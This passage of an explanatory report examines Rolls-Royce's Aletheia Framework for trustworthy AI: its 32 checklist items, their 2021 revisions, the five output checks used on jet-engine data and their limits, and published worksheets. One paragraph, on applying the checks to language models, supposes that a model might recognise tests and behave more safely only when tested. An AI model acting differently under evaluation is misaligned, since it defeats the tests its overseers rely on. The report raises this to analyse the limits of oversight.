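# The Aletheia Framework: Rolls-Royce's 32-item checklist for ethical and trustworthy AI

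## What the framework is and what its 32 items ask

The Aletheia Framework is a one-page checklist for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Rolls-Royce, the British maker of jet engines and power systems (a separate company from the car maker of the same name), published it in December 2020 and revised it a year later. Its 32 numbered requirements cover the social impact, accuracy and governance of an AI system. A project team writes its evidence beside each requirement before the system goes into use, and five requirements include checks that continue while the system runs.

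### Origin, dates and licence

Rolls-Royce developed the framework because its staff had proposed robotic inspection of critical components and the company needed a way to justify giving that work to a machine (Rolls-Royce, 2020). The trade news site RCR Wireless reported that the investigation took 12 months and credited the framework to R2 Data Labs, Rolls-Royce's data innovation unit. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the Rolls-Royce press release that accompanied publication, says that Lee Glazier, then Head of Service Integrity, led the assurance work and built the framework. It also says the framework is named after the Greek goddess of trust and disclosure.

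In *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, an article in the University of New South Wales's business magazine, UNSW BusinessThink, Glazier said the work began as a response to the ethical implications of job losses from automation. Workers did some of the affected inspections by hand in dark rooms. Glazier thought a company was almost obliged to stop giving people such work once an AI could do it just as well, but must then look after the people whose jobs change. Glazier's team involved the ethics, data science, manufacturing engineering and human resources departments and held talks with the unions. A speaker profile from MIT Technology Review also lists the European works council, through which a multinational company consults its employees in Europe. The unions' influence shows in four items (4, 5, 8 and 23), which mention employee representatives.

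Rolls-Royce also wanted the framework to be short. Glazier complained that guidance on ethical AI generally ran to 100 pages, which no data scientist would read. Rolls-Royce's assurance experts therefore took what to do from existing documents and based how to do it on the product safety principles that the company already used for jet engines. Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0 FAQ* lists four principal sources: *Developing an Ethical Future for AI* by Good Corporation, the EU Ethics Guidelines, a draft European Parliament committee report on industrial policy for AI and robotics, and the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California.

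Warren East, then chief executive of Rolls-Royce, announced the framework on 2 September 2020 at London Tech Week. Rolls-Royce had already shown it to outside experts from technology, pharmaceutical and automotive companies, universities and government. It reported that these experts had seen nothing as concise or practical, but this is the company's own account, and it did not name the experts in the announcement. Rolls-Royce published the framework on 14 December 2020. About a year after the announcement, Caroline Gorski, then director of R2 Data Labs, wrote in *Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December* (2021) that it had been downloaded nearly 2,000 times.

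Rolls-Royce released version 2.0 on 14 December 2021, with a separate spreadsheet for assessing bias. According to Rolls-Royce (2021), this version drew on lessons from trials with Musiio, a music-cataloguing start-up, and with a group of cancer specialists. It is still the version on the framework's web page (Rolls-Royce, *The Aletheia Framework*).

Rolls-Royce released the framework under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-ND 4.0). Anyone may copy and share it, even commercially, if they credit Rolls-Royce, but nobody may distribute an altered version without permission. This restriction is slightly at odds with the FAQ, where Rolls-Royce invites organisations to use the framework as inspiration for their own. A company can still rewrite the sheet for internal use, since the licence restricts only the sharing of adaptations. On the web page, Rolls-Royce disclaims any warranty that the guide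 is accurate, complete or fit for purpose. East goes much further in the foreword, telling organisations that follow the framework that they "can be sure that their AI project is fair, trustworthy and ethical".

### How the sheet works

The worksheet is a single A3 page with five columns: area, context, ethic, realisation principle and evidence. The three areas (social impact, accuracy/trust, and governance) contain 16 contexts, or subject headings. Each context has an ethic, a sentence that expresses a value. The 32 "realisation principles" state actions that put those values into practice. Rolls-Royce also calls them steps, facets and challenges, but this report calls them items.

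Item 10 shows how the framework turns an ethic into a task. It falls in the accuracy/trust area, under the context of safety, where the ethic is that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime. The task is a formal risk analysis. The project then records what it has done in the evidence column. For example, the team behind Rolls-Royce's engine inspection tool wrote on the company's published worksheet that it had compiled a risk review document with scores and mitigating actions.

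Rolls-Royce took several of the ethics almost word for word from its sources, so most of the framework's originality lies in its items. The safety ethic is the Asilomar safety principle, which Conn's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) quotes in full. The accountability ethic matches a sentence in the European Commission's 2019 summary of its guidelines, as EUbusiness reproduced it. The human impact ethic matches another sentence in that summary, except that it stops at sustainability and omits the Commission's final phrase, "ecological responsibility". The sheet also describes "doing good" as one of five key principles in the EU guidelines, but this comes from a draft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019), a law firm's summary, attributes those five principles to the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which the Commission's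 expert group put out for consultation.

The items are also less closely tied to their ethics than the layout suggests. Fifteen of the 32 items, on subjects as different as checksums, personal data and export law, fall under the same ethic: "For AI to succeed it must be trusted." That is a claim about what makes AI succeed, and a team could not work out from it what to do about export law or the other subjects, so it would have to rely on the items themselves.

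### Social impact: items 1 to 9

The wording in the tables below paraphrases Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0*, the booklet that contains the full 2021 text.

| Item | Context | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefits | Show that the AI improves the well-being of employees or the public, for example through safety, working conditions or job satisfaction. |
| 2 | Benefits | In addition to item 1, or instead of it, present a business case that the AI improves competitiveness. |
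| 3 | Human impact | Make clear where people and the system interact. Understand the effects on human behaviour and mitigate them where necessary. |
| 4 | Human impact | Analyse early, with human resources and employees or their representatives, which jobs may change and what retraining or redeployment is possible. |
| 5 | Human impact | Once an effect on employees is clear, explore upskilling or redeployment with the same people. |
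| 6 | Human impact | Assess whether the AI could harm the sustainability of any part of the supply chain and, as appropriate, of customers. |
| 7 | Human impact | Discuss any such harm with the suppliers or customers as soon as possible, so that they have time to adapt. |
| 8 | Communication | Talk frequently with all key stakeholders, in particular employees and their representatives, through a variety of channels. |
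| 9 | Loss of skills | Analyse whether the business needs to preserve any skill that the AI would erode, and how. |

The framework asks for a business case, which is unusual in an ethics checklist. Rolls-Royce says the purpose is to rule out "AI for the sake of AI", and the ethic for the context of benefits counts commercial prosperity as a form of good. Because item 2 includes the words "or instead of", a project that does nothing for the well-being of employees or the public can still satisfy this context if it makes the company more competitive.

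Items 6 and 7 extend the concern about jobs to other firms. "Sustainability" in these items seems to mean mainly a supplier's ability to stay in business, since item 7 is about giving partners the chance "to adapt to remain sustainable". If an engine maker automates an inspection, a firm that sells tools for the manual method could lose its market, and early notice gives it time to find other business.

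Item 9 protects the business, while items 4 and 5, which are easy to confuse with it, protect people. Inspectors who move to other work stop practising, and after some years the company may have nobody who can do the inspection by eye. That would also affect item 18, which calls for an independent check on the AI's results and suggests that a human could perform it.

### Accuracy and trust: items 10 to 21

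| Item | Context | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Safety/zero harm | Carry out a formal risk analysis, with emphasis on hazards to human safety. |
| 11 | Transparency and traceability | Assess the algorithms for bias or discrimination, and state their provenance. |
| 12 | Transparency and traceability | Use training data of good quality that is representative, and state its provenance. |
| 13 | Transparency and traceability | State the hierarchy of decision-making between humans and the AI. |
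| 14 | Transparency and traceability | Make clear how far the AI improves on a human, both as forecast and in fact. |
| 15 | Bias | State how the project has assured that the training data contain no unintentional or unethical bias. |
| 16 | Validity and reliability | Compare outputs with the range that is likely for the system (a sense check). |
| 17 | Validity and reliability | Test the system continuously on data with known and approved outputs. |
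| 18 | Validity and reliability | Assess a proportion of the same data by an independent method that already has approval. |
| 19 | Validity and reliability | Check that the right number of assessments has taken place. |
| 20 | Validity and reliability | Assure faultless transmission of data, for example with a checksum. |
| 21 | Sparse data interpolation | State and justify how sparse the training data are and what this does to the validity of the output. |

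Training data are the examples an AI system learns from. Items 11 and 12 concern provenance, a record of where an algorithm or data set came from. Engineers need this record for root cause analysis, which means tracing a fault back to its origin. They cannot do that if nobody knows which data the system learned from. Items 16 to 20 are the five output checks, which are used to monitor the system's results once it is in use.

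According to a note in item 15, the training set "may need a deliberate bias" if the AI's task is to detect anomalies. If one component in 1,000 has a crack, a model can learn to label every component sound and be right 99.9 per cent of the time without ever finding a crack. To avoid this, developers put far more cracked components into the training set than a factory would see. The ethic above item 15, that AI systems "must be free from bias or prejudice", is therefore too strong if "bias" means any skew in the data. The item itself excludes only bias that is unintentional or unethical. The note is in some tension with item 12, which since 2021 has required representative data. A team that adds extra defects to its training set would have to explain in what sense the set is still representative.

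In item 21, sparse data means data with gaps, and interpolation means estimating what happens in a gap from the examples on either side. For example, a model trained mostly on data from engines at very cold and very hot airports will still produce an answer for an engine at a temperate one, and that answer may look as reliable as the rest. Item 21 requires the team to say where the data are thin and why the output is still valid, but it sets no minimum amount of data.

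### Governance: items 22 to 32

| Item | Context | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Data protection | State whether the system involves, or will involve, personal data. |
| 23 | Data protection | Declare the legitimate purpose for using personal data, and confirm that the person, or an employee representative in the case of employees, has agreed. |
| 24 | Data protection | Design the system to protect the data from unwanted access ("privacy by design and by default"). |
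| 25 | Data protection | Make it possible to find one individual's data on demand and to update, amend or remove every trace. |
| 26 | Data protection | Send no personal data outside the relevant legal zone, such as the European Economic Area or the US. |
| 27 | Export control | Describe the data flows to an export control manager and obtain approval. |
| 28 | Confidential information | Declare all confidential information to an IT security expert and obtain approval of the protections. |
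| 29 | Cyber security | The same text as item 28. |
| 30 | Accountability | State who is ultimately accountable for the system's outcomes, and identify a business owner. |
| 31 | Responsibility for decisions | Make developer and tester, or the DevOps team, jointly accountable for the algorithm. They state how they have assured confidence in the parts they worked on. |
| 32 | Risks from re-use/transfer across processes | Use a formal method to assess how a transfer of knowledge between AI systems could fail, and review the result before proceeding. |

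Item 27, on export control, most clearly reflects Rolls-Royce's own business. A company that sorts music has much less to write under it. Governments restrict the export of military technology and of civilian technology with military uses, and the restrictions can cover technical data as well as hardware. Rolls-Royce's customers include armed forces and navies, so storing engine images on a server that staff in another country can open may already count as an export. This explains why the item covers "access/reading of data" as well as its transfer.

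Items 30 and 31 divide responsibility for the system. The business owner is responsible for what it does in the world, while the people who build and test it, or the DevOps team (which both develops and runs software), are responsible for the algorithm's performance.

Item 32 covers adapting an existing model to a new task, which developers often do because it is cheaper than starting again. An inspection model for one type of turbine blade might be moved to another type, where it could mistake normal wear for damage or the reverse. Approval for the old task is poor evidence that the model will work on the new one, so item 32 calls for a fresh analysis of serious failures, their causes and how to detect them.

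### What changed between 2020 and 2021

The 2020 booklet, Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework*, has the same three areas, 16 contexts and 32 item numbers as version 2.0. Rolls-Royce reworded 20 of the items for version 2.0 and left 12 as they were.

Several changes in the 2021 version widen what a project must consider. Item 1 originally covered only the well-being of employees, and now includes the general public. Item 3 covered the boundary between human and machine, and now also covers effects on human behaviour. Items 6 and 7 now include customers. Items 11 and 12 changed most. In 2020 they required only the provenance of algorithms and training data, so a team could have satisfied item 12 with bad data if it recorded the source accurately. The 2021 version adds an assessment of bias to item 11, and quality and representativeness to item 12.

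Other changes loosen the requirements. Item 10 used to prescribe a Process Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (PFMEA), an engineering method that lists how a process can fail, how serious each failure would be, and how people would detect it. Version 2.0 replaced this with "a formal risk analysis". Item 32 no longer mentions PFMEA either, though it still follows the method's outline of serious events, causes and detection. Rolls-Royce probably made these changes because not all hospitals and start-ups use PFMEA, and it said it had wanted to learn from its outside partners how to make the framework more flexible. However, "formal" now has no fixed meaning, so a weaker analysis can pass.

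Smaller edits also loosened the checklist. The IT security expert in item 28 no longer has to be "certified". The "very early" analysis of job changes in item 4 became "early", and consultation with employee representatives became consultation with "employees (or their representatives)", which would allow a company to consult staff directly instead of through a union. In items 25 and 32, "shall" became "should". Engineering standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, although Rolls-Royce may not have intended that strict distinction.

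The change to item 29 looks like a mistake. In 2020, it required a certified IT security expert to assess and approve all systems. In the 2021 booklet, it repeats item 28 word for word, under the heading of cyber security. Rolls-Royce has not explained the change, but a copying error is the most probable cause. The adapted sheet for cancer care, which Rolls-Royce also labels version 2.0, still requires an IT security expert to assess and approve "all systems" under item 29. On the engine inspection worksheet, the repeated text appears beside an answer about "all systems", which fits the old question better. Musiio's team treated item 29 as a repeat of item 28 and answered "As above, 28" on a worksheet that Rolls-Royce published.

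Because of the error, the printed booklet has no item that requires a security review of the whole system. Item 24 covers personal data and item 28 covers confidential information. A system that holds neither could still be open to tampering, and its team could complete the sheet without considering that risk. Users would do well to restore the 2020 wording.

### Whether a project must meet all 32

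Glazier said that Rolls-Royce first screens projects with a set of questions, and estimated that about 0.1 per cent of the company's projects may have an ethical impact and need to fill in the framework's sheet. For those projects, the framework is one part of a larger set of assurance checks, which Rolls-Royce calls the Digital Product Integrity Passport.

Rolls-Royce has published two different rules on how many of the items a project must answer. In the booklet, it describes the items as challenges that "must be satisfied" before an organisation can deem its project trustworthy and ethical. In the FAQ, it says a project does not need evidence for every item, since not all of them will be relevant or proportionate at every stage. A team may instead give a clear reason why an item does not apply. The FAQ's rule is more workable, since a system without personal data has nothing to enter under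 items 23 to 26.

The FAQ also allows exceptions for items that do apply. Rolls-Royce advises an organisation without an IT expert to do what it can and to explain why something may not "be achievable at that time". If a company cannot complete an item for this reason, the risk that the item addresses remains, which is not the case for an item that does not apply. Both can appear on a finished sheet as reasoned exceptions, so a reader can learn little from the number of completed rows without reading the entries.

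The person who reviews and signs off the AI product reads the team's evidence, which can be a prose explanation, an existing document, a code library or a link to a data store. Rolls-Royce requires the evidence to be robust enough for the reviewer to judge that the ethic will hold once the AI is in use. None of the 32 items sets a numerical pass mark. Item 14, for instance, requires a team to make clear how the AI compares with a human, but leaves the reviewer to decide how large an improvement is enough.

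## Checking inputs and outputs rather than the algorithm: jet engine data

Rolls-Royce seeks confidence in an AI system mainly by checking its input data and its results rather than the algorithm itself. On its map of how the framework fits the life of an AI product, Rolls-Royce labels the stage where developers create, train and test the algorithm "BLACK BOX", a term for a system whose inner workings an observer cannot see or does not examine.

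### The case for leaving the algorithm alone

Warren East defended this choice in his London Tech Week speech, which RCR Wireless' *Rolls-Royce intros ‘breakthrough’ framework for ethical AI in Industry 4.0* quotes at length. He argued that inspecting the algorithm itself forces a business to reveal sensitive and proprietary work, is hard for regulators, and gives only a snapshot of an algorithm that is still learning. East said a company can instead check outputs every few minutes as the algorithm evolves, at comparatively little cost. In its 2021 press release, Rolls-Royce added that algorithms are highly complex, and that leaving them out makes the framework quick to use and applicable to any kind of AI.

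The snapshot argument holds only for systems that keep learning in service. Many developers train a model, freeze it and release it, and an examination of a frozen model stays valid until the next release. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends that early uses of machine learning in military aircraft rely on models that "remain fixed" and operate within defined conditions.

Intellectual property is a reason to keep an algorithm from outsiders, but not from a company's own reviewers. In the FAQ, Rolls-Royce lets each organisation decide what to leave out of its evidence to protect intellectual property, as long as it explains the omission.

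Complexity is probably the best of these arguments. A large neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and an engineer can read all of them without learning what the network will output for a particular engine. Running the network and checking its output is more direct.

The framework does cover the algorithm in items 11 to 14, where a team gives its provenance, assesses its bias, states which decisions belong to the AI and which to people, and compares its performance with that of humans. Rolls-Royce added the bias assessment in version 2.0, but stated in a press release the same day that the framework "does not scrutinise algorithms themselves". That statement is consistent with the bias assessment if a team assesses bias without examining the algorithm's internal workings, for example by comparing error rates for different groups of people or types of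 engine. Item 11 does not prescribe a method, so a team could also examine the internal workings.

### Checking what goes in

Items 12, 15 and 21 cover the inputs, with questions about the origin, quality and bias of the training data and any gaps in it. These questions matter more when nobody inspects the algorithm, because a model can learn a fault in its training data and reproduce it consistently.

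Version 2.0 came with a spreadsheet called the bias module. On the lifecycle map, a team completes the module if its system is so complex that the risk of bias is difficult to assess. In the press release, Rolls-Royce describes the module as a pre-configured Excel file adapted from a "tried and tested" way of managing risk in very complex and novel systems, but does not name the method.

According to Gorski, Lee Glazier created the module, and it covers bias in requirements as well as in algorithms and data sets. Bias in requirements is easy to overlook. For example, a company might specify that an inspection system must find the same defects as its human inspectors. If the inspectors tend to miss cracks near the root of a blade, a system that meets the specification will miss them too, even if the developers made no mistake with the data or the algorithm.

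In 2021, Rolls-Royce wrote in the FAQ that it was only "kicking off" quality assurance for its inputs, which included training data, test data and the continual feed of new data. It also said there was a big gap globally in how to do this. Its output checks were further developed.

### The engine analytics

Glazier used engine monitoring as an example to explain the output checks at the AI Summit in London, the news site TechInformed reported. About 3,000 Rolls-Royce engines are in the air at any given time. They send sensor data to the ground, where software processes it in three minutes and flags anomalies. An engineer then decides whether the airline needs to act, perhaps by changing a fuel filter.

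Rolls-Royce runs more than 150 algorithms on each engine from its first day. Glazier said engineers can plot sensor readings in two dimensions, but "beyond that, humans really can't cope". A newer AI system therefore examines all the sensors at once. It learns from the engineers and the existing algorithms what a good engine looks like over its first flights, then looks for deviations from that pattern.

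This monitoring is not safety-critical, because engines undergo thorough inspections before they fly. Rolls-Royce also wanted to use AI to decide when to replace components, which is safety-critical. Traditionally, engineers replace a part after a fixed number of flights. A model can instead estimate the stress that each part has undergone, so that less stressed parts stay in the engine for longer. If the estimate is too low, however, a worn part stays in use. Glazier said that this use of AI needed regulatory approval, and TechInformed presents the five output checks as Rolls-Royce's way of showing regulators that the tool is safe.

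### The five output checks

The sense check (item 16) compares results with the system's likely range. It would catch a unit conversion error that made every part appear to have ten times its normal life, but not a wrong answer that looks plausible. Rolls-Royce may have weakened this check when it reworded it. In the 2020 booklet, the check compared "inputs with likely outputs", which suggests a range that depends on the data for each engine. Version 2.0 refers only to likely output ranges for the system. A check against the fleet's range could accept an estimate of 4,000 remaining flights that is normal for the fleet but far too high for an engine that has spent years in desert heat.

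For the continuous test on known answers (item 17), Glazier said that the system processes data from half a million flights every 12 minutes, and that the team already knows what the result should be to ten decimal places. He argued that a malfunctioning system would almost certainly fail to match it. Rolls-Royce monitored up to 8,000 flights a day in 2020, according to RCR Wireless, so half a million flights would be about two months of traffic at that rate.

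This is convincing for faults that disturb the calculation. A corrupted file, a failing processor or an unintended software update would probably change a digit in the output. But a fixed known-answer test only shows that the software still behaves as it did, not that it is right about new data. If airlines start to fly an engine on dustier routes than any in the stored data, the system can pass the test every 12 minutes while its estimates for those routes are wrong. The same applies if sensors become less accurate with age, since the stored readings do not change. Rolls-Royce says in the FAQ that the five checks together identify drift, but this one cannot detect drift that comes from a change in the incoming data. The test would also preserve any mistake in the approved answers. Item 17 allows synthesised data, so a team can at least add invented examples of faults that no engine has yet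 had.

The test to ten decimal places is also hard to reconcile with the argument that algorithms are always changing. A model that learned from yesterday's flights would give slightly different answers today, and would fail the test even if the new answers were better. Its developers would have to accept a looser match or approve a new set of answers after every update. Glazier's figure suggests that the part of the engine software under test stays fixed, at least between releases.

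The independent check (item 18) is the only one of the five that tests whether plausible answers about new data are correct. A second, already approved method assesses some of the same data. In the FAQ, Rolls-Royce compares this to working out whether last year's energy use would have cost less with another supplier. Glazier gives the example of running the same engine data through different algorithms to check whether they return the same answer. A disagreement can reveal drift, a badly trained model or a type of engine that the model does not handle well.

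However, the check cannot reveal an error that both methods make. This is a real possibility because the AI learned partly from Rolls-Royce's existing algorithms. If some of those algorithms also serve as the reference, their agreement with the AI is weaker evidence that the AI is right. TechInformed does not report which algorithms Rolls-Royce uses for the check. Companies also adopt some AI because it can find patterns that people and older software cannot, and the approved method cannot confirm those findings. Item 18 therefore suits an AI that takes over an existing task, such as visual inspection, better than one that does something new.

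Item 19, the completeness check, checks whether the system has made the right number of assessments. If 8,000 flights land and the system produces 7,990 results, ten engines have gone unexamined, and the other checks might not reveal it. The team needs to get the expected number from a separate source, such as the airlines' flight records, because a file that never arrived will also be missing from the system's own log. Even a matching count does not show that the results are right, and a duplicated result can hide a missing one. TechInformed refers to five tests but does not describe this one.

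The data transmission check (item 20) typically uses a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from the data. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means the data changed on the way. This detects accidental corruption but not a faulty sensor, whose wrong reading arrives intact. An ordinary checksum also offers little protection against tampering, because an attacker who alters the data can recalculate the checksum.

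The checks can miss bias, although Rolls-Royce claimed in its 2020 announcement that they prevent biases from developing undetected. According to RCR Wireless, the company intended the same five steps for uses such as sifting CVs. A system that marks down applicants from one group could still produce scores in the normal range, reproduce its approved answers, process every application and receive all its data intact. Only the independent check might expose the bias, and only if the second method does not share it and somebody compares the results by group, which item 18 does not require. Rolls-Royce now says more cautiously, on the framework's web page, that the checks can detect bias in service "if comprehensively applied".

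### How many outputs a team needs to check

In 2020, item 18 called for an independent assessment of "the same data". Version 2.0 calls for only "a proportion" of it to be assessed and adds that a human could do the work. This change makes the check practical when the second method is slow, but the team can miss errors by chance.

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong, that the team picks outputs at random, and that the reference method is always right. The probability that a sample of *n* outputs contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.999^*n*, or about 63 per cent for 1,000 outputs and 95 per cent for 3,000. The table also covers other sample sizes and an error rate ten times lower.

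| Outputs checked | Chance of finding an error if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | Chance if 1 in 10,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A team that checks 3,000 outputs and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but it has learned little about much rarer errors. That rate might be excellent for tagging songs but unacceptable for deciding how long a turbine disc can stay in service.

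Checking also takes time. If the system produces 8,000 outputs a day and the team checks 100 of them, it needs 30 days to check 3,000. By then, about 240 wrong outputs will have gone into use. It is also optimistic to assume that the second method is always right. If it repeats half of the system's mistakes, 1,000 checks have only about a 39 per cent chance of revealing a disagreement.

### What outside testing cannot settle

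Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only enter inputs and read outputs may miss failures and learn little about the causes of those they find. They wanted auditors to have access to a model's internal workings and to information about its development. They were writing about outside auditors, who often have much less information than a Rolls-Royce team with its own training data and design records, but output testing has the same limits for both.

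Rolls-Royce concedes in the FAQ that the framework "won't tell you what exactly has gone wrong, just that something has gone wrong", and that people must then find out why. This division of labour is reasonable, and it explains why items 11 and 12 require provenance. A warning is useful even if it doesn't identify the fault, but the people investigating must be able to examine the model. A company that built its own model can do so, whereas one that rents a model from a supplier may have no right to examine it, and would then know only that the system had failed.

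The reply does not help with rare failures, because diagnosis can begin only after a check detects a problem, and in a safety-critical system the first sign of a rare fault could be an accident.

In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety regulator said that AI tools may not need qualification (formal approval of the tool itself) if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should undergo qualification to a level that matches the risk. EASA thus accepts the central idea behind Rolls-Royce's approach, that good enough checks on outputs can reduce the need to examine the tool. But its condition is stricter than item 18, because checking a proportion of the outputs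 is not full verification. Reviewing every alert from the engine monitoring system is not full verification either, because nobody reviews the engines that the system wrongly passes as normal.

EASA also holds that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". This view supports the framework's questions about training data, but also extends review to the learning process.

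### Whether the checks work for language models

Rolls-Royce designed the five checks before chatbots became common, and they work much better for a system that turns sensor readings into numbers than for one that writes text. The completeness and data transmission checks can be used on text systems unchanged, since they do not depend on the content of the output, but the other three are harder to apply.

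A language model has no narrow range of likely outputs. A sense check can reject an empty answer or one in the wrong format, but a false statement in fluent English would pass. There is also usually no single right answer to compare with. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), who studied quality assurance for AI in industry, name non-deterministic behaviour as one of its particular challenges, because the same input can produce different outputs. A team would have to replace the match to ten decimal places with a score, such as the share of test questions that the model answers acceptably, and a small decline in that score could be due to chance. Repeating a fixed set of questions would still be worthwhile for a company that rents a model, because it could reveal that the supplier has changed the model.

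Known-answer tests also depend on a system treating test data like any other data. This is a safe assumption for software that calculates engine wear, but a language model may recognise a test. Suppose a new version of a model misbehaves less often in tests than the old one, but is also better at recognising them. It could be behaving more safely in general or only in tests, and the test outputs alone could not show which.

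A person or a second language model can do the independent check by reviewing a sample of answers. People are slow, and a second model trained on much of the same text may repeat the first one's errors. The checks work better when a company gives the model a narrow task. If it only sorts maintenance reports into ten categories, every output must be one of those ten, and engineers can prepare examples with known answers.

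### From the checklist to certification

Glazier has since worked on AI that makes safety-critical decisions without a human. He told UNSW BusinessThink that the Aletheia Framework would become one of six frameworks. It is free because it deals with ethics, and the other five are meant to provide "a route to certification of AI". He said he had discussed the work with three regulators and the Ministry of Defence, and that the regulators were very positive. Their reported support is not approval, and the article does not quote any of them.

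According to a speaker profile from MIT Technology Review, Glazier developed QA4AI for Rolls-Royce, a governance system "proposed to assure" fully automated AI, including in potentially safety-critical uses. A profile from The AI Summit London describes a complete assurance process for "Fully Autonomous Safety Critical AI", which may be the same work, but does not use the name QA4AI. Neither profile explains how the system works or whether it includes the five further frameworks, and Rolls-Royce offers neither QA4AI nor those frameworks for download on its Aletheia page. The name can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues use "QA4AI" as a general abbreviation for quality assurance of AI systems.

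European regulators have begun to write the rules that such a system would have to satisfy. In November 2025, EASA published detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for consultation, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) described as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026, EASA published a draft third issue of its technical guidance on AI. According to EASA, the draft extends the guidance to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also explores Level 3 AI, EASA's term for automation with limited or no human intervention in real time, which is the level closest to Glazier's aim. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for each area of aviation.

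EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and data drift after deployment. The five output checks would provide part of the answer. EASA also suggests asking how the applicant selected and labelled its data, whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the applicant verified that the model performs well on new data. A company could run all five checks correctly and still be unable to answer these other questions.

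## Three published worksheets: engine inspection, music tagging and cancer care

Rolls-Royce has published two completed worksheets, one for its own engine inspection tool and one for the music start-up Musiio. It has also published a cancer care version with an empty evidence column. The two completed worksheets are the main public record of what teams write when they use the checklist.

### From screening to sign-off

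An assessment at Rolls-Royce starts with the screening questions, which Glazier calls "sentencing questions". Glazier told UNSW BusinessThink that staff had initially dreaded more governance, and the questions exempt nearly all of them from it. Glazier's estimate of 0.1 per cent refers to all Rolls-Royce projects, most of which do not involve AI, so it does not show what share of AI projects are exempt. The screening questions are not on the worksheet, and a team that answers them wrongly may never reach the 32 items.

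A team that needs the sheet gathers its evidence before deployment and submits it for sign-off. Glazier thought this review affected behaviour, because people "know that I'm going to be looking at that project". The five output checks continue once the system is in use. The sheet is only one part of the Digital Product Integrity Passport, so a short answer on it may have a fuller version elsewhere in the passport. When Rolls-Royce wrote its FAQ, it was still extending the passport across the business, to both customer products and internal tools for product design and supply chain management.

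According to TechInformed, the evidence is also meant for stakeholders and auditors. They would find it hard to tell what the reviewer thought, because the worksheet has no column for a decision and neither completed sheet gives a reviewer's name or a date. This matters because Rolls-Royce says in the FAQ that the framework "assumes positive intent" and that a superficial assessment has little value. A reviewer therefore has to catch weak answers, and both completed sheets have some.

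### The Intelligent Borescope

A borescope is a camera on a thin tube that an inspector feeds into an engine to see its parts without dismantling it. The Intelligent Borescope adds software that guides the operator to the right view and a neural network that picks out features in the images. On the worksheet Rolls-Royce published, the project team wrote that inspectors work beside the aircraft in 50-degree heat, cold, wind or rain, and sometimes climb inside the fan case and turn the engine by hand.

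According to the team's answers on human control, the inspector watches while the tool captures data, then selects, adjusts or approves the features the AI has detected, and makes the final decision on the engine. The job still needs two operators, who cross-check the work, so the team expected no change in staffing.

To train the model, the team sampled engines at different stages of life, with different airlines, operations, equipment and inspectors. This is a good answer to item 15, on bias, because a model trained only on images from one airline in a dusty region might have learned to treat heavy wear as normal. The team also wrote that it had recorded the data's full provenance.

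Several other answers do not match their items.

| Item | Requirement | The team's answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Assess the algorithms for bias and state their provenance | Development follows Rolls-Royce software standards | Any mention of bias or provenance |
| 14 | Show the improvement in insight over a human, forecast and actual | Processing time fell by more than 75% | Accuracy, and the forecast |
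| 18 | Assess some of the same data by an independent, approved method | Four validation steps | A second method for engines in service |
| 20 | Assure faultless transmission of data | Structured storage and a log file | A way to detect corrupted data |
| 21 | State how sparse the training data are and what effect this has | The data represent "variations across different levels" | Where the data are thin |
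| 30 | State who is accountable and identify a business owner | The inspector makes the final decision | The business owner |

The time saving in item 14 is useful to an airline with an aircraft on the ground, but it does not show whether the tool finds as many cracks as a person does. The team listed an accuracy test under item 18 but did not give the result. The 75 per cent saving also applies only to processing time. If processing takes two hours of an eight-hour inspection, the whole job becomes less than a fifth shorter.

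For item 18, the team compared the results with a benchmark data set, measured their accuracy, ran the model on data not used in training, and checked whether repeated measurements agreed. These are sensible tests of the model, but they do not independently check its results on the engines it later inspects. The inspector's review comes closer, since a person looks at what the AI has detected. However, the inspector sees the AI's suggestions first, and it is easier to reject a wrong mark than to notice an unmarked crack. To meet item 18 properly, the team could have inspectors assess a sample of engines by the old method without seeing the AI's output.

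The team's log file would help here because it already records which points the AI detected automatically and which included manual adjustments. More frequent corrections by inspectors could be an early sign of drift. The completeness check is also well designed because the tool notifies the inspector if there are fewer checks than components in the set.

The answer to item 30 would be a good answer to item 13, on which decisions belong to people, but it does not address accountability for the system. It mentions no owner, though Rolls-Royce may have removed a name before publication. An owner matters because if the model missed one kind of damage on every engine of a certain type, no single inspector would be likely to see the pattern, and somebody would need the authority to withdraw the tool.

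Some of the social impact answers are thin. On items 6 and 7, which concern harm to suppliers, the team replied that its devices were more capable than those of other suppliers and that the technology would encourage those suppliers to advance. This reads more like marketing than an analysis of who might lose business. The team still planned to send a letter to partners. Under item 9, it wrote that there was no loss of skills, which is doubtful over the long run because inspectors will measure damage by hand less often.

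Item 8, on communication, is missing from the text of the published PDF, which goes straight from item 7 to item 9. This may be a layout error, since the other two sheets include the row. The team wrote under item 4 that it had told "wider groups" about the method, but item 8 calls for frequent discussion with employees and their representatives.

Six of the answers refer to company documents, standards or processes, including the risk review and the validation records. Rolls-Royce reviewers can check these, so the sheet may have been adequate for an internal decision. Readers outside the company have to trust the team that the documents exist and are good enough.

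### Musiio's music tagging

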